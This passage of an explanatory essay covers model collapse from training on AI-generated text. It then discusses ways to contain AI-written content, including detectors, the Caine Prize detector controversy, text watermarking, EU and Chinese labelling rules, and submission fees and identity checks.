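With 100 numbers per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With a million numbers per round, 99.99% remains.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance, which keeps its expected value constant. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the curve still eventually shrinks to a single point. The expected variance stays constant only because the curve gets much wider in a few runs. In a typical run with 100 numbers per round, about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also drifts from where it started.

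Larger samples don't prevent the loss of variety if people publish only the output they like best. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) represent this selection by drawing each sample from a narrower curve than the fitted one. If that cuts the variance by 10% each round, about 35% of the original variance remains after ten rounds, whatever the sample size.

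### The experiments behind the worry

Both papers first circulated in 2023. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so a lower score is better.

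The model trained on the real articles scored 34. Later generations trained without any of the original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance got only slightly worse when each new training set included a random 10% of the original text.

Conditions in this experiment were in some ways harsher than on the web. The models generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which removes variety from the start, and each generation learned from a single predecessor. Shumailov and colleagues also further trained existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, because they thought the cost and emissions would be too high for a test of the idea.

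Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators from scratch. When each generation learned only from its predecessors' pictures, handwritten digits became illegible by the tenth generation and faces developed a cross-hatched pattern. Favouring the best-looking pictures preserved quality but made variety disappear faster. Adding a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline, while adding enough new real images in every generation prevented it.

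### Adding to the pile

Old web text remains available when a new model comes out, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing old training text with machine-written text and adding to it. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

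They also proved a result for linear regression, which estimates a straight-line relationship between some inputs and an output. Each round has *T* examples with *d* inputs, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ². The fitted model then produces outputs for the next round, with fresh noise. After *n* rounds, the expected error is:

- if new data replace old data: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*
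- if new data join old data: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times the first model's under accumulation.

The difference comes from each new batch's share of the training data. When each batch replaces the last, every model keeps its predecessor's whole error and adds another of the same size. When batches accumulate, the batch from round *i* is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/*i* as much. Its contribution to the squared error therefore shrinks as 1/*i*², which is fast enough to keep the total below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

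Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, and the larger training set is only part of the reason. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, but on a set as large as the accumulated data would be, the error still rises without limit, though slowly, reaching about five times the original after 100 rounds.

The proof assumes that every batch is the same size. If machines wrote ten times as much each year as the year before, the newest batch would always make up most of the data, and the older text would offer much less protection. The proof is also about average error, which can hide the loss of rare things. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Their language experiment could hardly have detected such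 a loss, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level.

### Eight meanings of collapse

In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In some papers it means that error grows without limit, in others it means any increase in error, and in others it means that rare material disappears. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

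Such differences help explain results that sound contradictory. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better. Yet King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers think a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse. Dohmatob's proof is about whether a model keeps improving, and a model that has stopped improving can still be very good. The King's researchers are concerned with models that end up producing gibberish.

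Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much or how fast. They calculate that in the simplest mathematical model, the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data, so with as much text as exists, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. This makes chance losses less worrying, but people may also publish only the most typical or polished output, which narrows the data however much there is. Two members of the team also worked on the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent.

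### Tests on real training data

In 2024, *FineWeb*, a paper from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data, compared 96 Common Crawl snapshots by training two models on text from each. Phrases ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common in snapshots from after early 2023, but models trained on the latest snapshots did well. A far smaller share of the text was machine-written then than now, and Hugging Face warned that the result might not hold for much larger models.

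Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web pages and two kinds of machine-written text: rephrased web pages and textbook chapters generated from keywords. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on the generated textbooks, or on a mixture that was two thirds textbooks, did notably worse than those trained on ordinary pages.

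So where the information came from seems to matter more than who chose the words. AI-assisted text resembles the rephrased pages when a person supplied the content. A content farm's articles are closer to the textbooks, though less carefully made. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training, so they could not see whether losses build up over several generations.

Some developers now add machine-written text on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes Nemotron-CC, a training collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them rephrased by models. That 30% share is close to the best proportion Kang and colleagues found. These developers know which text is synthetic and can adjust the amount, but they can't do this with slop their crawlers pick up unnoticed.

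Filters can remove some of that slop. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, mixed human and machine-written text without labels and trained a detector to tell them apart. They then selected training texts so that those the detector judged human appeared more often. This prevented collapse in two small models, and improved them when there was enough human text. The method might work less well on the web, where detectors miss much of the text that a model has only polished, though such text is probably the least harmful kind.

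Filters that judge only the surface quality of a text are less useful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed nonsense to AI companies' crawlers. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 pages from one of these tools, Nepenthes, and one of those pages ended up in the FineWeb training collection. A FineWeb filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence, although a sentence on it about the population of Las Vegas set the Red Sox, a baseball team, against the Dutch. One page among 443 million documents does no harm, but the filters the paper tested did not separate such nonsense from sound pages of the same kind.

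Filtering can also throw away useful text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), larger models with enough training did better when trained on an unfiltered sample of the web than on any of five filtered versions. All of that text was from before 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence about filtering out machine writing. Still, it suggests that developers should be wary of discarding odd but genuine pages, because rare material is likely to be found there.

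### Many models writing at once

Most collapse experiments follow a single line of models, whereas thousands of models now draw on the same web and add to it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that a variety of models reduces the loss of knowledge. If each of five models independently has a 30% chance of losing a particular fact, the chance that all five lose it is about 0.2%. But models that learn from the same pages, and whose developers reward similar answers, may well lose the same facts.

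*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that collapse in a network of models is not inevitable and depends on whether a model receives data from unstable sources. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats contamination like an infection that passes from data to models and back. The comparison is reasonable, but measuring the rate of infection would require data on what developers train on.

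### Better models on a more polluted web

New models became far more capable between 2022 and 2026, even as machine-written text spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that polluted data would soon make models useless.

The improvement in newer models is weaker evidence against a small loss from AI-generated text than against a large one, because so much else changed. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and developers also used more computing power and better methods. If these changes cut a model's error by 30%, they might have cut it by 35% with cleaner data, but comparing the new model with the old one wouldn't reveal the difference. Developers also filter their data, so models may be improving because the filters work, even if unfiltered AI-generated text would harm them.

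Ordinary tests could also miss the damage. If 1% of a test covers rare subjects and a model's error on them doubles, its average error rises by only about 1%. Speakers of a small language or people with an unusual illness might notice the damage long before it showed up in test scores.

So far, there is little evidence that AI-generated text in training data has harmed the public. It is more likely to burden developers, who have to find human text and filter out the rest. Aaron Snoswell of the Queensland University of Technology expects filtering to bring diminishing returns as machine writing becomes harder to recognise. Large companies already hold human text from before ChatGPT, and according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, they have ways to prevent collapse. Newcomers, and people who train their own chatbots on other models' output, may be more exposed.

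The public could feel the effects sooner through search. *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's answers also narrow, even without retraining, when it looks up documents it wrote itself. A company can't prevent this by cleaning its training data.

### An experiment over several generations

Researchers could test how AI-generated text online affects later models by training three groups of models over five generations, with four different models in each generation. One group would train only on human text. The other two would train on a growing share of machine-written text, with new human text added each generation. A detector would filter the data for one of these two groups. The researchers would know the origin of every text but withhold it from the detector.

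This would take 60 training runs, or about 19,000 hours on a single high-end chip at the size Hugging Face used. That is less than a third of what its comparison of snapshots took. Small models write worse than commercial chatbots, so the researchers should repeat part of the experiment with larger models to see whether the damage shrinks.

Researchers would need to measure error on rare subjects and small languages separately from average error. If models trained on unfiltered text fell behind, but those trained on filtered text kept up with those trained only on human text, the harm would be the cost of filtering, which developers would pay. If the models trained on filtered text also did worse on rare material, users would be worse off however much developers spent on filters. If all three groups did equally well on everything, model collapse would be a poor reason to worry about AI-generated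 text flooding the internet.

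## Whether the flood can be contained

A harm that people can prevent cheaply or undo afterwards deserves less concern than a permanent one. The earlier comparison of dangers used an invented figure of $100 billion a year for the flood's direct damage. If measures costing $5 billion a year prevented 80% of that damage, the total cost would fall to $25 billion a year, and the flood, which already ranked last by expected loss, would fall further behind. Each dollar spent on the measures would prevent $16 of damage, which is a good reason to act soon even though the flood is not the gravest danger.

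That calculation counts only money. Some measures also turn away or falsely accuse honest writers, and those costs don't appear in any institution's budget.

### Detectors as gatekeepers

A magazine could run every submission through a detector and reject whatever the detector flags. Suppose 1,000 stories arrive, and models wrote 300 of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 270 of the model-written stories, misses 30, and wrongly flags 7 of the 700 written by people. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 35.

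The accusations become less reliable if the detector deters people who use AI. If models wrote only 100 of the next 1,000 stories, the detector with the 5% rate would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 45 human writers. A third of the accusations would be false, up from about one in nine.

A detector's advertised error rate may also not apply to the texts a particular editor receives. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of machine-written texts in languages other than English, so it would be almost useless to a Spanish magazine. Among English pages, Open Pangram falsely flagged fewer human-written texts than Binoculars on government and university sites, but more on commercial ones.

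Honest writers risk being falsely accused of using AI every time they submit something. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a writer who submits 20 stories has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people whose style resembles a model's, so a few writers would be accused wherever they submit while most would never be.

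### The Caine Prize

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, The Atlantic published an article suggesting that the story was AI-generated. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the article cited the AI detector Pangram, which had flagged almost the entire text. Kundizeza denied using AI.

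The prize's organisers spent a month reviewing the case. They interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the data stored with the drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, there were four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stood. The organisers also concluded that detectors alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

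The Atlantic told NPR that the same detector had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. This is weak support, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still have a 7% chance of passing all 25. Pangram's record elsewhere is better evidence. For example, it wrongly flagged only one of 800 older court complaints. But even a detector with a very low error rate can't settle an individual case when people scan many stories. If they checked 800 human-written stories with a detector that wrongly flags one in 800 on average, they would have about a 63% chance of accusing at least one innocent writer.

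Drafts also have limits, since they show when somebody worked on a text but not where each sentence came from. They are still evidence of how this particular story was written, whereas a detector's score is based only on its wording.

Kundizeza had drafts to show, but a writer who works in a single file or discards old versions would have had less evidence. He told NPR that even after the review, some people would still be suspicious of his work. The review was also far too slow for routine use. If the magazine in the example spent just two hours investigating each of its 277 flagged stories, the work would take one person more than three months.

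NPR notes that all the authors accused in this year's literary scandals were nonwhite. The Trinidadian winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was cleared after a similar review. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt dropped from their longlist a novel by a Haitian-Canadian author who denied using AI. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. A 2023 study found that many detectors wrongly flagged English by non-native writers, but most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Bias could still affect whose work gets checked. If people check Black authors' stories at four times the rate of white authors' stories, Black authors will face false accusations at four times the rate, even if the detector's false-positive rate is the same for both groups.

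For 2027, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers and publish a process for handling suspected AI use. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), nobody may run a story through a detector without the writer's consent. A declaration takes an honest writer only a few minutes, but it doesn't prevent others from signing falsely.

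### An arms race

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote on Schneier on Security in February 2026 that detection is an arms race in which the defenders' AI "will never achieve supremacy". They doubt that any editor or technology can distinguish human from machine writing for long, and expect that magazines that want only human work will eventually accept submissions only from authors they trust.

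Evading a detector is cheap, which supports their pessimism. At the prices quoted earlier, a model can write a 5,000-word story for about a third of a cent. If one version in ten gets past a detector, a sender with access to that detector needs about ten attempts, which cost around three cents in total. Keeping the detector private, or limiting how often each person can use it, would make this harder.

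Defenders can help without winning outright. Spam filters have never ended spam, yet email remains usable. The magazine Clarkesworld says it has an adequate way to tell human-written stories from machine-written ones, but Schneier and Sanders say nobody knows how long its method will keep working.

A detector also can't distinguish honest writing help from fraud, as Schneier and Sanders do. A cover letter that a model polished may contain as many machine-written sentences as one in which it invented work experience, so an employer would learn more by checking the work experience.

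### How a text watermark works

Watermarking software marks text as the model generates it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary randomly into two halves, green and red, and then slightly raises the probability of every green token. It makes a new split for each token. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

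Human writing contains about 50% green tokens, because people write without knowing the key. If 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, a 200-token sample will contain about 120 green ones. Only about 0.3% of human texts of that length would contain at least that many by chance. For 600 green tokens out of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a billion, so long texts are much easier to identify than short ones. Predictable passages are harder to mark because few other words would fit, as when a model completes a famous quotation.

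Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because replacing a word changes both that token and how the vocabulary is divided for the next one. If a paraphrase removes the signal at 70% of positions, the share of green tokens falls from 60% to 53%. About 22% of human-written texts with 200 tokens would score at least that high, as would about 3% of those with 1,000 tokens. A sender could paraphrase the text with an unwatermarked model on a laptop.

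The main advantage of watermarks over detectors is that the company adding the watermark can calculate the false-positive rate and set it as low as it likes. A person who writes like a chatbot is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else. But a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, which may have come from an unmarked model or been carefully paraphrased. Watermarks therefore work best against people who don't try to hide their use of AI, probably including many who send text in bulk.

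### Europe's labelling law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required such marks since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), so it is too early to know how well companies are complying.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to meet the requirements. Images and videos need both a watermark and signed information stored in the file. Plain text can't carry signed information, so it needs only a watermark, which companies must apply to any text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Because watermarks in shorter texts may be less reliable than those in very long ones, the code lets companies restrict the checking tool to verified experts, which could leave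 an ordinary magazine editor unable to use it.

Signing the code is voluntary. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The companies bear most of the cost, because they usually have to offer the checking tools free of charge. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that tools for detecting unmarked content remain optional, because the drafters did not think them mature enough for a legal requirement. It is also unclear who is liable when somebody removes a mark and spreads the content.

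A separate rule requires labels that readers can see, but it is narrow for text. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The rule probably doesn't cover most product descriptions, cover letters or short stories, so it would do little for many of the institutions under strain.

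For news sites, the exception may matter more than the label. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the review must include fact-checking, and the responsible person or company must be publicly identifiable. If a content farm publishes 1,000 news articles a day and pays someone $15 an hour to spend 20 minutes checking each, the checks cost $5,000 a day, while generating the articles costs about a dollar. The rule would restore much of the cost that models removed, if regulators could find the owners of anonymous sites and penalize them.

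Evidence suggests that social media platforms leave much AI-generated content unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded images and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with standard marks intact, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. The platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects. They also commonly removed the hidden marks after upload, so a copy posted elsewhere would be harder to recognise as AI-generated.

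These figures don't cover text, but the figures for text are unlikely to be better, because copying and pasting removes any information stored in the file. Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that labels can also make people doubt true claims and more readily believe misleading AI-generated posts that carry no label. If a third of misleading AI-generated posts have labels, readers may take the rest for genuine.

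### China's rules after a year

China has had stricter labelling rules since September 1, 2025. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) explains that AI companies must put hidden information in every file and add a visible label where the public might be misled. Users must declare AI-generated posts, and platforms must look for undeclared ones. A company may supply a version without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

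The authorities do enforce these rules. In April 2026 the internet regulator penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for labelling failures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). In September it announced that a campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)). But the campaign also covered impersonation, violent material and harm to children, so these figures don't measure compliance with the labelling rules.

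Such totals also need to be compared with the number of posts on the platform. OCPL reports that the social platform Rednote dealt with nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts between January and April. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day, or more than a billion in that period, so it acted on roughly one in 7,000. This could mean that such posts are rare or that Rednote misses most of them. OCPL also found that many clearly AI-generated videos on Rednote and WeChat still had no label in early June.

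China's government has unusual control over its internet, but it has not made labels on AI-generated content dependable. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels, and taking a screenshot removes hidden ones. Users also complain that their own writing gets labelled as AI-generated when it follows a popular template, and some artists have livestreamed themselves at work to prove that they made their art. China has no binding standard for how well platforms must detect unlabelled content, so there is no agreed limit on how much AI content they can miss or how much human work they can mislabel.

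### Limits, fees and proof of identity

Other measures make sending text harder without trying to identify who or what wrote it.

A cap, such as arXiv's limit on papers, takes few resources to run and makes the workload predictable. With a cap of two, someone who wants to submit 100 papers needs 50 accounts, so the cap works only if accounts are hard to get.

A submission fee can make bulk sending unprofitable. If a magazine pays $600 for a story and charges $3 to consider one, submitting makes money on average only if more than one in 200 submissions succeeds. An honest writer with a 1% chance of acceptance can expect $6 for the $3 fee. A bulk sender with a one in 10,000 chance can expect six cents, which was enough to make a profit when submitting was free. Reducing the reward can have a similar effect, as when curl stopped paying for bug reports.

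Three dollars is twelve minutes' work at $15 an hour, but a full day's pay for somebody who earns $3 a day. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest writers. If the magazine returns it for every story that seems sincere and wrongly keeps 1% of honest writers' deposits, the average honest submission costs three cents. Writers would still need the $3 and a way to pay online.

American federal courts show the limits of a fee. They charge $405 to file a case, except for people too poor to pay, yet cases filed without lawyers have surged. The surge might have been greater without the fee, but $405 clearly doesn't stop everyone who believes they have a claim. Fees should work much better against bulk senders than against individuals who use a chatbot to pursue a grievance, and those individuals account for much of the strain on public services.

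Requiring proof of identity makes caps and bans harder to evade, because a person can't easily replace a passport, but it also reduces privacy. Members of Kyle Kingsbury's Mastodon server might have to send identity documents to a volunteer moderator, and a leak could expose their sexuality to an employer or a hostile relative. A server could instead require an existing member to vouch for each applicant, but that would shut out people who don't know any members, who may need the community most.

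A trusted organisation could also check each person's documents once and issue a digital token that proves the holder is a real person without revealing their name. A forum could then allow one account per token. People without documents would still be excluded, and others might rent out their tokens. None of this shows who wrote a text, since people can submit AI-generated text under their own names.

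### Signs that containment works

A fall in submissions would not be enough to show that a deposit works. Suppose a deposit cuts a magazine's machine-written stories from 300 to 100 and its human-written ones from 700 to 560. The editors have 34% less to read, but they also receive 140 fewer human-written stories. If most of those would have come from established authors who were sending too many, the magazine loses little. If most would have come from first-time writers, it has reduced its editors' workload by deterring people it will need in ten years.

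A magazine could test a submission deposit by requiring it in half of its monthly reading periods, chosen at random. It would then compare the hours editors spent per accepted story, how long authors waited, and how many first-time and foreign authors submitted. A council could test appointments or identity checks in the same way, and count how many people with a valid claim gave up.

Anyone who uses a detector should regularly test it on texts of known origin. If it flags none of 300 human-written texts similar to those it normally checks, the user can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Adding stories from the newest models every few months would show whether evaders were getting past it more often.

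Researchers could test labels on AI-generated text by publishing human-written and machine-written texts through ordinary services and counting the correct, missing and false labels. They should repeat the test after copying each text and after paraphrasing it once. Regulators could run the same test instead of reporting how many items they removed.

Containment would be working if waiting times stayed short, false accusations stayed rare and newcomers got through as often as before. These results would need to hold for several years while models improved. If waiting times stayed short only because newcomers had stopped applying, the institution would have shifted the harm to them instead of containing it.
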